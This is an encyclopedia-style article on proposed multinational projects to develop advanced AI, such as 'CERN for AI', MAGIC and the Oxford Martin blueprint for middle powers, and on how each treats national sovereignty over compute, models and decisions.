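# Multinational projects to develop advanced AI and their treatment of national sovereignty

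## What joint AI development would involve, and the main kinds of proposal

A multinational AI project is an organisation through which several governments fund and oversee the building of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). None yet exists on the scale of the leading AI companies. Since 2023, researchers, think tanks and a few politicians have proposed many such projects, for two main reasons. Some worry that companies in the United States and China will control a technology on which every other country will depend. Others worry more that competition among developers will make the technology dangerous, and want to replace it with a single shared project. Depending on which concern a proposal addresses, a government might buy a share in a model it could not afford alone, or promise to stop anyone on its territory from building one.

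### Models, computing power and the case for sharing costs

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. It contains many billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the developer feeds the model text and other data while a procedure changes the weights step by step to improve the output. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. Running it to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference.

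Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can then download these open-weight models and run them on their own machines, though the licence may restrict how they are used. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, prohibits most military uses, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a plan for countries other than the United States and China to build advanced AI together. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, which they can cut off. A country that relies on an open-weight model avoids that risk for that model, but it still has to wait for someone else to make and publish the next one.

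Both stages need computing power ("compute"), mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Because chips differ so much, analysts convert them into "H100 equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. The usual method, described in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, is to divide a chip's peak number of operations per second by the H100's, so a chip with half the peak speed counts as 0.5. The unit is rough because it ignores memory and software, which matter a good deal in practice.

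The economic case for joint development is that countries can share the cost of training a model, which is the same whether a thousand people or a billion go on to use it. Inference costs, by contrast, grow with use and arise in each country where people use the model. If countries split the training cost equally, adding members lowers each country's share but not its inference costs. Abecassis and colleagues use $480 million, excluding salaries, as the cost of the leading training run of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4. Ten equal partners would have paid $48 million each, and each could have had the whole model, since copying the weights costs almost nothing.

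That arithmetic makes joint development look slightly better than it is. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier pays for experiments, failed attempts and several large runs in every generation, so *F* recurs. Each member also still needs chips for its own inference, whether at home or rented. Because one training run produces one model, the partners have to agree on what goes into it, where it is built and who may use it. A country that can afford to build alone decides those matters itself.

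### Where the compute and the developers are

In 2025, Abecassis and colleagues assumed that the United States controlled about 75% of AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They cite Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, which found that as of May 2025 the United States contained about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters, large groups of AI chips that work together. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a cluster's location does not settle who uses it, because many customers rent computing power over the internet from abroad. It is therefore safer to say that the United States contained this share than that it controlled it.

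Newer figures are more lopsided. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, updated on 27 October 2026, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States, about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips, and about 18% is in all other countries combined. The American share is rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese press report on the same data, puts it at 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models. These figures do not show that China's share fell from 15% to 10% in a year, because the older figure comes from a list of clusters and the newer one from customs and production records.

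The 2025 blueprint's absolute numbers are more doubtful than its percentages. Its chart of October 2025 shows 1,079,000 H100 equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined, or just under 1.4 million in all. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. Global capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, which is far too slow to explain the difference. ChinaTalk's estimate for China alone is about 2.8 million, counting smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, though it claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten. The chart evidently covers a small part of the world's chips. Its proportions may still be about right, but its totals are not a sound basis for estimating what a group of countries could pool.

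Private companies own most of this hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. So the machines may be in one country, belong to a company from a second, contain chips from a third and serve customers in a fourth, and each of those countries' governments has some power over them.

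The developers of frontier models are at least as concentrated. Poleg charts Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026 and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. Europe's best-placed company is Mistral, in Paris. Writers on the subject call countries such as France, Japan, Canada and South Korea middle powers. These countries have strong researchers, money and some large data centres, but none of them alone can match the United States or China.

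A joint project would have to keep up with a leading company, which would take less computing power than matching the whole United States. Most AI compute probably does not go to the top developers, according to Epoch AI, because cloud companies and other businesses use it for other things. But the amount needed to keep up is rising quickly. Epoch AI's page on *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

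### Four kinds of proposal

Two questions sort most of the plans. Would the members build models together? And could anyone else still build comparable ones?

In a middle-power project, the members build AI together without imposing any bans. The 2025 blueprint is the best-known plan of this kind. Its central argument is that countries that cannot reach the frontier separately might do so by pooling chips, researchers and data. Two months earlier, Public AI (2025) had proposed a similar project, an "Airbus for AI" that would be a shared laboratory "for the rest of the world".

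A US-led project would also build AI jointly, but it would include the strongest country. "Intelsat for AGI" is the main example. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work. Intelsat was the international satellite consortium that the United States led from 1964, with votes weighted by members' stakes. Such plans can differ on whether outsiders, or the members' own companies, may keep developing rival models.

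An exclusive project would be the only one allowed to do the most advanced AI work. One proposal is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), an international body that would do all of this work while a worldwide moratorium stopped everyone else from creating AI with more than a set amount of compute. In *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear*, MAGIC would release results only after its researchers had shown them to be safe, and all signatories would share the benefits.

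Under the remaining plans, governments agree on limits to AI development instead of building AI together. Each government supervises the developers on its own territory, and inspectors check compliance with the agreement. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a strict version, a draft treaty that would postpone the development of AI far more capable than humans and verify compliance. The paper acknowledges that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI and that inspections could leak sensitive information.

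| Kind | Example | Who joins | Who decides | What is banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-power project | The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues | Countries with real AI strength, without the United States and China | Member governments oversee; appointed managers run it | Nothing |
| US-led project | Intelsat for AGI | The United States and partner countries | Members, by weighted vote | Depends on the plan |
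| Exclusive project | MAGIC | Ideally every country with advanced AI | The consortium | Advanced development anywhere else |
| Inspection without joint building | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Ideally every country with advanced AI | Each government at home, under agreed limits that inspectors check | Work towards superintelligence, until the parties judge it safe |

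These kinds of proposal can be combined. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allies alongside an inspection agency and a treaty modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

Many of these plans have been called a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954 and still run together. The phrase has become shorthand for almost any public or international AI effort.

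The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that used the label "CERN for AI". It found four meanings: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial developers, an international institute that tests models for safety, a way to keep Europe competitive in compute, and a joint project to build frontier models. This account of the catalogue comes second-hand from a reply under the LessWrong post *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, and the person who posted the reply said they had written it with the AI model Claude. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) similarly distinguished five concepts and found no consistent opinion on the form, function or purpose of such a body.

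People use "CERN for AI" to mean different things. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, uses the phrase for a merger of the frontier efforts into a single, highly secure project, which comes close to the exclusive kind. The Center for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European institution that would build trustworthy AI, at a cost of €30–35 billion over three years. Chatham House describes an international coalition that would research safer AI without racing to the frontier. A supporter of a CERN for AI could therefore want more frontier models, only one, or just better tests of the existing ones.

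The European Commission has used the term "CERN for AI" most loosely. In Paris in February 2025, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of replicating CERN's success, but the plan was for "gigafactories", very large AI data centres. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'* asked whether the country that hosts CERN could take part. A Commission spokeswoman replied that the initiative was normally for EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic. European AI researchers objected in Science Business's *The European Commission is playing with words*. They noted that CERN rests on a treaty, takes only public money, answers to no single government or company, and gives every member both a scientific and a political delegate, all features that data centres lack.

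### From 2023 to 2026

The idea was in circulation by the middle of 2023. A reading list that the European research network CLAIRE keeps on its own *CERN for AI* page includes a letter to the *Financial Times* from that June which already dismissed such talk as rhetoric. The first careful survey of the options came out the following month. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, listed the jobs that might need doing internationally and grouped them into four possible bodies:

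- a Commission on Frontier AI, to establish what experts agree on, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate;
- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, on the lines of the IAEA or the International Civil Aviation Organization;
- a Frontier AI Collaborative, to develop or acquire advanced AI and spread access to it, comparable to the vaccine alliance Gavi;
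- an AI Safety Project, to give safety researchers compute and access to models, with CERN as a precedent.

Ho and colleagues used CERN as a model for safety research, but modelled the body that might build frontier AI on other institutions. They rated joint development only a "maybe" for spreading the benefits of AI, for safety and for easing geopolitical rivalry. They gave a "yes" for easing rivalry only to monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. They hoped the Collaborative would help mostly people in poorer societies without the means to use advanced AI, while the 2025 blueprint was intended to benefit fairly rich countries afraid of dependence. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, co-wrote both papers.

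MAGIC followed later in 2023. In July 2024 von der Leyen included a European "CERN for AI" in her programme for a second term, and that September the Center for Future Generations published a detailed design for one. Most of the plans in the table date from 2025, and the blueprint and the draft treaty on superintelligence both appeared that November.

In June 2026 the US government used export controls, which let a state stop goods and services from going abroad, to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, then the leading frontier model. Access did not return until July. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that Washington acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and had barely considered its allies, which is worse for them because it means they could lose frontier AI by accident. Leicht still thinks that leverage and secure access deals are the best course for most countries, but adds that a government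 that cannot count on them needs its own frontier model, whatever the cost. In September the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown, which revived plans for common limits and inspection. CERN itself has taken up AI on a more modest scale. In October it agreed with Mistral to build a model for collider physics, with no budget or timetable announced, as CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* reports.

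## What countries mean when they claim sovereignty over AI

When users lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, much of the reaction abroad was about sovereignty. That is odd in legal terms, because the US government had given an order to an American company about an American product, and no other country lost territory, diplomatic recognition or the right to make its own laws. But those countries did lose something, and "sovereignty" has several meanings besides the legal one. A government that joins a multinational AI project may give up sovereignty in one sense to gain it in another.

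Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a workshop that month, calls the term politically potent but ambiguous. It suggests "AI agency" instead, meaning a country's ability to carry out choices that serve its interests. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) similarly defines pursuing sovereign AI as trying to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests. Both definitions probably describe what governments want, but they are too broad for comparing plans, because nearly every plan gives a country more agency in some respects and less in others. Four narrower claims are easier to check.

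### Four claims under one word

A government that claims sovereignty over AI may mean legal authority, the right to make and enforce rules about AI on its own territory. A country can have full legal authority over AI without having any AI industry. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes China's "cyber sovereignty" policy, set out in a 2010 white paper, as the most assertive version of this claim. Under that policy, the state controlled what people could read online and shut out Google, Facebook and Twitter. The paper describes the European idea of digital sovereignty as looser, covering choice and agency for society as a whole.

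Governments also want to make their own decisions without interference from foreign states. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) gives a recent example involving Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter. Under the draft, a country could not belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. A government that followed it might have to stay out of a joint AI project that its own parliament wanted to join.

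Most writers use "sovereignty over AI" to mean the practical capacity to build or run it. García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) say in *Programmable Sovereignty* that the dominant view treats a state as sovereign to the degree that it builds, owns and can reproduce the technology. By that standard, only the United States and, to a lesser extent, China qualify. Chatham House reports that South Korea's lead AI strategist has called for "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part of the system depends on a foreign company or government.

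No country could meet this standard if it were applied strictly. Tanner and colleagues conclude that full-stack sovereignty is infeasible for almost any country because a few places dominate the supply of minerals, chips and other inputs. Even the United States depends on TSMC for its best chips. Brookings, which co-published their study, discloses donations from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC, all of which would lose business if countries built everything themselves. But the concentration of chip-making is easy to confirm from other sources. Since a definition of sovereignty that no state meets doesn't help in choosing between plans, it makes more sense to define capacity as how much a country can do without outside help, and for how long.

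Assured supply is a different aim from building national capacity. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that failing to access and use the best systems is one of the greatest threats to sovereignty, and that leaders should not try to own every model and data centre. On this view, a country that only rents AI could be in a good position, as long as nobody can cut it off. The two aims compete for money. A national model a year behind the frontier adds to capacity, but the same budget might have bought better access to a stronger foreign model.

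### Krasner's four senses of sovereignty

Political scientists had pulled the word apart long before AI. Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, distinguished four meanings:

- International legal sovereignty is mutual recognition. Other states accept a country as independent and able to make agreements.
- Vattelian sovereignty, named after the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel, is the exclusion of outside authority, both in law and in fact.
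- Domestic sovereignty refers to the structures of authority inside a state, and to how effectively they regulate behaviour.
- Interdependence sovereignty is the ability to control what crosses the border, such as goods, money, people, ideas and diseases.

Krasner calls these "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together". During the Cold War, the states of eastern Europe had full recognition even though the Soviet Union deeply penetrated their domestic structures. Somalia in the late 1990s could not regulate its borders, but it kept its Vattelian sovereignty so long as no outsider tried to influence how the country was governed. The list also distinguishes authority, the right to act, from control, the ability to make something happen.

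Legal authority over AI fits this scheme well as part of domestic sovereignty, and so does freedom from interference, which is Vattelian sovereignty. Capacity fits badly, because domestic control for Krasner means that officials can get people to follow the rules, and a state can do that without being able to train a language model. Similarly, few people would call a country less sovereign because it has never built an airliner, and most countries haven't.

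Assured supply fits poorly under interdependence sovereignty, even though models and chips cross borders. Krasner was writing about states that cannot stop or steer a flow, such as illegal drugs or mobile capital, while a country that imports AI wants the flow to continue and fears that someone else will stop it. In June 2026, the United States was the country that had control over its border.

About half of what governments call AI sovereignty lies outside the classical concept. That half may matter more to them than the rest, but a state that loses its supply of foreign AI has usually suffered no legal wrong, so it cannot demand the supply back as a right. It has to get a promise of supply by treaty or contract, find another supplier, or build its own AI.

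A joint AI project would depend on its members' legal recognition as states, because recognition allows states to bind themselves. Nobody disputes this recognition for France or Japan in arguments about AI. Krasner gives the example of the European Union, whose members used their legal sovereignty to sign treaties that set up a court and a monetary authority above them, voluntarily giving up some Vattelian sovereignty. Krasner calls such a deal a contract when each ruler accepts limits on condition that the others do too, and coercion when a stronger state uses threats to make a weaker one worse off. A joint AI project among willing members would be a contract, though in Krasner's terms it would still compromise their autonomy.

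### Pooled and delegated authority

States can share authority by delegating it or by pooling it, and people often confuse the two. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) defines delegation as "a conditional grant of authority by member states to an independent body". Pooling is joint decision-making among the members. How much authority they pool depends on the voting rule, whether each member must ratify the decision, and how far the decision binds them. Members that each hold a veto may pool very little authority, even if they meet every week.

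A state that delegates authority to an independent body risks that body pursuing its own agenda, while a state that pools authority with other governments risks being outvoted. In a joint AI project, governments would pool authority by voting on whether to publish a model's weights, and would delegate it by giving an appointed safety board the power to halt a training run.

Governments can give up their vetoes in an international organisation without delegating much authority to its staff, and vice versa. The International Maritime Organization decides by simple majority but gives its staff mostly secretarial work. In the Andean Community, a group of South American states, the secretariat drafts legislation and can take members to court, but governments keep their vetoes over final decisions. Across 72 organisations in 2010, Hooghe and Marks found practically no correlation (0.02) between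 how far governments had given up their vetoes and how much authority they had delegated to staff.

They also found that when an organisation handles a wider range of policies, its members delegate more and pool less. They attribute this to governments' fear of losing a vote on something that matters at home. How this applies to AI is unclear. A joint project would formally have one task, building models, but people would use those models in schools, hospitals and armies. If governments judge the project by its uses, they will probably want vetoes.

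Keohane (2002) argues that a state can still gain more control over what happens to it by sharing authority, in an essay first published in 1995 and included in *Power and Governance in a Partially Globalized World*. When economies are closely linked, foreign firms and governments make decisions that shape life at home whatever the law says, so exclusive authority at home brings less control than it used to. But other countries still want a state's consent, so Keohane describes sovereignty as a "bargaining resource" that a state can trade for influence over others' policies. Developing countries did something like this over the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, when they used their power to withhold consent to obtain a fund for switching to less harmful chemicals.

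A middle power has no vote on what OpenAI or Anthropic trains. In a joint project with ten equal members it would have one vote in ten, which is a gain if the project produces a model worth having. The gain is largest for countries that had no control to begin with. A country that could build a comparable model alone would be giving up full control of it for one vote in ten. Attitudes toward sovereignty also differ. Keohane (2002), in *Ironies of Sovereignty*, observes that the European Union has moved away from the classical idea of sovereignty, while the United States has become one of its staunchest defenders.

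The British politician Geoffrey Howe defined sovereignty as a nation's practical capacity to maximise its influence in the world. During Britain's argument over Europe, the historian Noel Malcolm objected in *Power Is Not Authority* (1991) that this confuses power with authority. A terrorist holding hostages has power over them but no authority, while a wartime government in exile may have authority but hardly any power. If sovereignty meant power, only an all-powerful state would be fully sovereign. Malcolm instead defines sovereignty as constitutional independence. On that definition, a small country next to a strong one is sovereign as long as it is not legally subordinate, and a country that becomes legally subordinate loses its sovereignty even if it gains influence.

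Malcolm accepts that a state can delegate the exercise of its authority, as Britain did to NATO, because it can take that authority back. Malcolm distrusts the word "pooling" because it suggests that a country can keep its sovereignty and give it away at the same time. Malcolm's test for sovereignty is fairly easy to pass. In 1991 European laws already bound Britain on many economic matters, but Malcolm still counted it as sovereign because it could denounce the treaties. Britain left in 2020, although Keohane had thought that bargaining away sovereignty to the European Community might be effectively irreversible. Joining a joint AI project that members may leave would therefore not end a country's sovereignty in Malcolm's sense.

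A narrower form of the reply still holds. A veto lets a state guarantee that a particular thing will not happen, while a vote only changes the odds. Better odds are usually enough for an annual budget, because a member that loses this year can win next year, but they may not be enough for an irreversible decision.

States do seem to mind being outvoted. Heinkelmann-Wild and Daßler, in *The tyranny of the majority?*, found that members are significantly more likely to leave an organisation the more authority it pools through majority voting, and less likely the more it delegates to independent bodies. Their explanation is that majorities override minorities, while independent bodies tend to look for decisions that most members can accept. The finding on delegation is less secure, because the same two researchers had argued in *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International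 Organizations* (Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) that pooling and delegation both drive states out.

### Four test cases

The table applies the four claims to arrangements that a government might describe as sovereign AI.

| Case | Legal authority | Freedom from interference | Capacity | Assured supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A US model in a domestic data centre | Met, but US law may apply too | Fails | Chips on site; cannot build the model | Fails |
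| An open-weight Chinese model on domestic machines | Met | Mostly met | Can run and adapt it; cannot build it | Met for this version only |
| A national model trained on imported chips | Met | Partly met | Met while the chips last | Met for the model, not for chips |
| A jointly owned model, released against a member's wishes | Met, but hard to enforce | Fails on this decision | Met jointly | Met |

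Suppose a health ministry uses an American company's model on servers that the company runs inside the country. National law applies to the building and to the patients' data. But the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel US-based companies to hand over data they store abroad, as Chatham House explains, and the Canadian government warned of such foreign legal claims in a November 2025 white paper. American authorities therefore have power over data held inside the country, even if they never use it. The company can also withdraw the service, or its government can order it to. Chatham House credits data centres built by foreign firms with "partial sovereignty gains". That seems right for the buildings, the power supply and the skills, which would remain if the company left, but the country would lose the model.

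The Chinese case is better for sovereignty. Once a ministry has downloaded the weights and runs them on its own machines, neither the developer nor Beijing can switch that copy off, and no data has to leave the country. Germany's dispute over DeepSeek, in which the app faces bans from app stores on data protection grounds, concerns the installed app rather than the published weights. The developer did choose the training data, and a buyer cannot discover everything about a model's behaviour by inspecting it, which is a good reason for caution about using it in a power grid or an army. But this is foreign influence, and Krasner's Vattelian sense of sovereignty is about foreign authority. The ministry also has no guarantee of getting later versions.

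Japan's Noetra project is an example of a national model that depends on imported chips. It has investment from 44 companies and organisations and is developing models for robots and factories, on a planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings points out that this leaves it exposed to US jurisdiction. If the US banned further sales, Japan could keep using finished models and chips it had already installed, but it would quickly fall behind as others added computing power. Washington can also attach conditions to the next sale, which gives it some leverage over the project even without a ban.

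Suppose eight of ten members vote to publish the jointly owned model's weights, and one of the other two objects because criminals could use the model for cyberattacks. The objector has nearly everything that advocates of AI sovereignty ask for. It owns a share of the project, has its own copy of the weights, and need not fear that a foreign supplier will withdraw the model. It even has the authority to ban the model at home, although it would have little control over the model's use there once the weights were public.

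The outvoted member could not prevent the release, and leaving the project afterwards would not recall the file. Malcolm's test, whether a state can take its authority back, does not account for this loss. Had the vote gone the other way, a member that wanted publication could have tried again in six months. That difference is an argument for requiring unanimity, or near-unanimity, only for irreversible decisions. Brookings proposes that a middle-power coalition take major allocation decisions by supermajority and delegate technical ones to professionals. A release could plausibly count as either. If the professionals decided it, the objector would not be outvoted, because no government would have a vote.

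### Sovereignty by degrees

Chatham House argues that complete self-sufficiency in AI is impossible even for the superpowers, but that other countries can attain some control and leverage. It recommends that middle powers choose among four approaches. Treating sovereignty as a matter of degree works well for capacity and supply, which a country can have more or less of. It works less well for authority over a particular decision, such as the release in the last example, which a government either could or could not have blocked.

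A country that specialises tries to become indispensable in one part of the supply chain. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print advanced chips, and Taiwan has the chipmaker TSMC. Specialising gives others a reason to keep supplying the country with a model, though it does not produce one. Chatham House warns that a country can lose such assets, as Britain did when Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Stanford FSI notes that a country might be able to use its leverage only once before its customers find alternatives.

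A country aligns when it commits to one superpower's technology in return for access. The United Arab Emirates did this from a strong position, with cheap energy and ample money, and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data centre programme. Alignment is quick and avoids most of the cost of development. However, the country gives up much of its freedom from interference, since it may have to adopt its patron's standards and has little recourse if the patron's priorities change. Chatham House advises governments to put the terms in writing and keep enough expertise at home to be able to leave the partnership.

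Joint AI projects are a form of sharing, the approach in which countries pool resources and bargain together. This makes it harder for a superpower to isolate any one of them. Chatham House thinks sharing works best where members face common threats, trust each other and can enforce discipline. It also thinks small groups may meet these conditions more easily than the EU. It expects sharing to give the EU a degree of autonomy but not to make it a frontier AI leader, which is less than advocates of a joint frontier model hope for.

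Some countries hedge by buying from several suppliers and building their own systems only where independence is essential. Japan combines Nvidia chips and American cloud services with domestic telecoms firms and Japanese-language models. If one supplier withdraws, another can take over, provided the government has insisted on compatible systems from the start. That takes skilled staff. A country that buys from firms in the United States, China and Europe may also arouse suspicion in all three.

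None of the four makes a country fully sovereign, as Chatham House accepts, and a government that chooses none of them will still have its laws, its borders and its seat at the United Nations. But Brookings warns that dependence on American or Chinese AI could leave this formal sovereignty "superficially intact" while practical control weakens. Malcolm would call that a loss of power, not of sovereignty. It can happen without anyone noticing, because no treaty or vote marks it. For example, an agency might adopt a foreign platform, accumulate data in the supplier's format and have staff who learn only that system. After some years, the government would still be legally free to switch, but doing so would disrupt services that people rely on daily.

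Under the Brookings proposal, countries would pool only what needs scale, including large training runs and computing infrastructure, and keep applications and deployment under national control. They could also continue their own projects and their partnerships with American or Chinese firms. Each government would still make most of its everyday choices about AI, but members would decide jointly on matters concerning the shared model, such as what goes into it and whether to publish it.

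## The Oxford Martin argument that middle powers should build together

Brookings would have countries pool large training runs and little else. In their November 2025 blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues argue that middle powers have to attempt such runs. Twenty-nine people signed it, including seven from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. One of the seven, Charles Martinet, was the lead drafter. Most of the others work at European universities and policy organisations, many of them French. The signatories also include three people from Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, a researcher at South Korea's KAIST and a former principal scientific adviser to the Indian government. Nobody signed on behalf of a serving government or a company that trains frontier models.

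### The argument in five premises

Abecassis and colleagues write about "bridge powers", their term for middle powers that have substantial AI talent, data and compute but lack the scale to stay at the frontier alone. Their case comes down to five premises:

1. Frontier AI will matter greatly. Economies, laboratories, public services and armies increasingly rely on it, and human-level AI is plausible in the near future.
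2. A country that buys frontier AI from American or Chinese suppliers becomes dependent. The suppliers or their governments could copy its data, degrade or cut off the service, keep the best capabilities for themselves, build their own values into the models, or demand worse terms of trade.
3. A country that limits its use of frontier AI to avoid this becomes weak. It falls behind in productivity, science and military strength.
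4. Open-weight models and national champions, meaning domestic AI companies that the state relies on, do not get a country out of this choice.
5. A group of bridge powers can reach the frontier by pooling compute, researchers and data.

The conclusion also requires that members lose less, in money and independence, by joining the partnership than they would by remaining dependent. The blueprint discusses the money at some length but covers the loss of independence much less.

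Most of the evidence is for premise 5. European public supercomputers already exist and much larger data centres are planned. Most training data is on the public internet, and partners could share the high cost of paying experts to label and correct examples. On talent, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes anyone born elsewhere who has spent a whole career in California, so it measures how many people a project could try to recruit rather than how many would join.

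A table in the blueprint compares the partnership with three alternatives. Here it is in condensed form, with words in place of the original's symbols:

| Strategy | Competitive with the frontier? | Protects sovereignty? | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Partly: several months behind, and access can be restricted | No: exposed to denial of service and licence limits | Yes: low initial cost, but continuing dependence |
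| Adopt open models | No: more than six months behind, and the gap could grow | Partly: reduces foreign dependence without ending it | Yes: low direct cost |
| National champions | Partly: behind the frontier, with fragmented efforts | Partly: may need a lot of foreign ownership | No: expensive for each country, and duplicates infrastructure |
| Multinational partnership | Yes: through pooled resources and technical choices | Yes: collective governance and guaranteed access | Yes: shared costs and economies of scale |

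Abecassis and colleagues adapted the table from Public AI's "Airbus for AI" proposal and added an assessment of the partnership. The partnership rates best in every column, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the first three rows describe things countries already do, including the faults that experience has exposed, while the last row describes how an organisation that does not exist would work if its designers' hopes were met.

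The table's options can also be combined. A health ministry can rent an American model for most of its work and keep an open-weight model on its own machines in case the rental stops. This costs little and gives the ministry a near-frontier model in normal times and a weaker one in a crisis. The table omits this combination, which is probably the partnership's most serious competitor.

### How the partnership would work

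The first of the blueprint's five design features is a semi-distributed structure with only a few core facilities, because researchers need a critical mass of colleagues. There would be fewer core facilities than member states, so some members would host none, but they could contribute computing power over the network. Abecassis and colleagues point to a Franco-British collaboration on federated learning, a method in which separate computing centres train one shared model while each keeps control of its own data. They accept that concentrated compute will still perform somewhat better. The host countries' laws, including export controls, would normally apply to the core facilities, and the blueprint proposes no treaty clause to stop a host from using those laws against its partners.

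Members would share the costs by contributing money, hardware, data or staff. They might all receive the same licence to the results, or licences scaled to what each contributed. They would have to protect what each company or country brought to the project and agree who owns what they develop together. Trade secrets matter more here than patents, since the leading companies avoid disclosing their most important techniques. Countries could join at different levels, from founding member to research partner.

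The project's commitment to responsible development is meant to be both a goal and a way to recruit researchers who dislike the secrecy of the big companies. The project would also offer them adequate pay, frontier-scale equipment and democratic backing. This may well attract some of them, but a project that guards trade secrets and restricts findings for national security reasons will be less transparent than they might expect.

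Member states would oversee the project, but appointed managers would run its operations autonomously so that training runs are not delayed while ten governments reach agreement.

Finally, the partnership would make selective technical bets instead of trying to match the companies' spending. It would fund many small exploratory projects and a few large training runs, with a focus on trustworthiness and new algorithms for reasoning. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes a similar club of AI middle powers and suggests AI for robots as one such bet. Leicht is sceptical that this gets around the shortage of compute. If a radically better method exists, a company with more compute and more top researchers will probably find it first. If a new method takes less compute to discover than to exploit, the large companies could copy it and exploit it sooner.

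### What the founders would still have to decide

The blueprint contains no voting rule and does not specify what "oversight" by member states would mean. Suppose the managers want to train a model that may turn out to be very good at cyberattacks, and three governments object. If oversight includes the power to halt the training run, those governments have real control, but the project may be slow. The project will be quick if oversight only means receiving reports, but the governments will be unable to stop the run.

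Abecassis and colleagues also leave it to the founding members to decide how the finished models reach users. In a note, they list licensing, a central service that members can access, open release, other options and combinations of these, and they assume licensing for illustration. The options affect sovereignty very differently. A member that receives the weights under licence can keep running the model after a quarrel, while one that only uses a central service depends on whoever runs it, much as it now depends on an American company. Under open release, every member has the model, but so do the United States and China, so the partnership loses most of the bargaining power it would get from controlling access. The founders would therefore have to make rules to secure the "guaranteed access" promised in the table.

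The blueprint seems to treat sovereignty mainly as independence from outsiders. The dangers it lists come from the United States and China, or from companies there. It recommends minimising the use of compute that is foreign-owned or in non-member states, but counts compute in another member state as the partnership's own. The sovereignty benefits it promises members are less foreign dependence, more protection against coercion and more autonomous decisions.

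Abecassis and colleagues do refer to equitable sharing, distributed decision-making and computing centres that keep control of their data. They also argue that members with different strategic interests would find it hard to agree to withhold the technology from others. They present this disagreement as a safeguard for outsiders, but do not discuss what happens to a member whose view does not prevail.

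On balance, the reading is right. The blueprint omits rules that are too important to leave out, even from a short memo that is meant to start a negotiation and says it does not want to pre-empt the founders' sovereign choices. A fast-moving project has to let either a majority or its managers decide, and either way a government gives up control over some decisions. If every government keeps a veto, the project loses the speed that the fourth design feature calls for. A finance minister who reads that sovereignty will be "reinforced" cannot tell which of these arrangements the country would be joining.

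### How much is the frontier worth?

Events could undermine Premise 1 more easily than the other premises. If cheap models are nearly as good as the best ones, there is little reason to pay for a place at the frontier. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, written by Winter-Levy and two colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), argues that whether a place is worth paying for depends on how fast the frontier moves and on the "frontier premium", meaning how far the best systems are ahead of open-source models and other inexpensive substitutes.

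The combinations produce four scenarios. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large. One company or a small group has systems that others cannot easily copy, and the US government has the incentive and the ability to ration them. The other three scenarios, judging by their names, seem to pair slow progress with a large gap ("Tiered Access"), fast progress with a small gap ("Transform or Die"), and slow progress with a small gap ("Adopt for Advantage").

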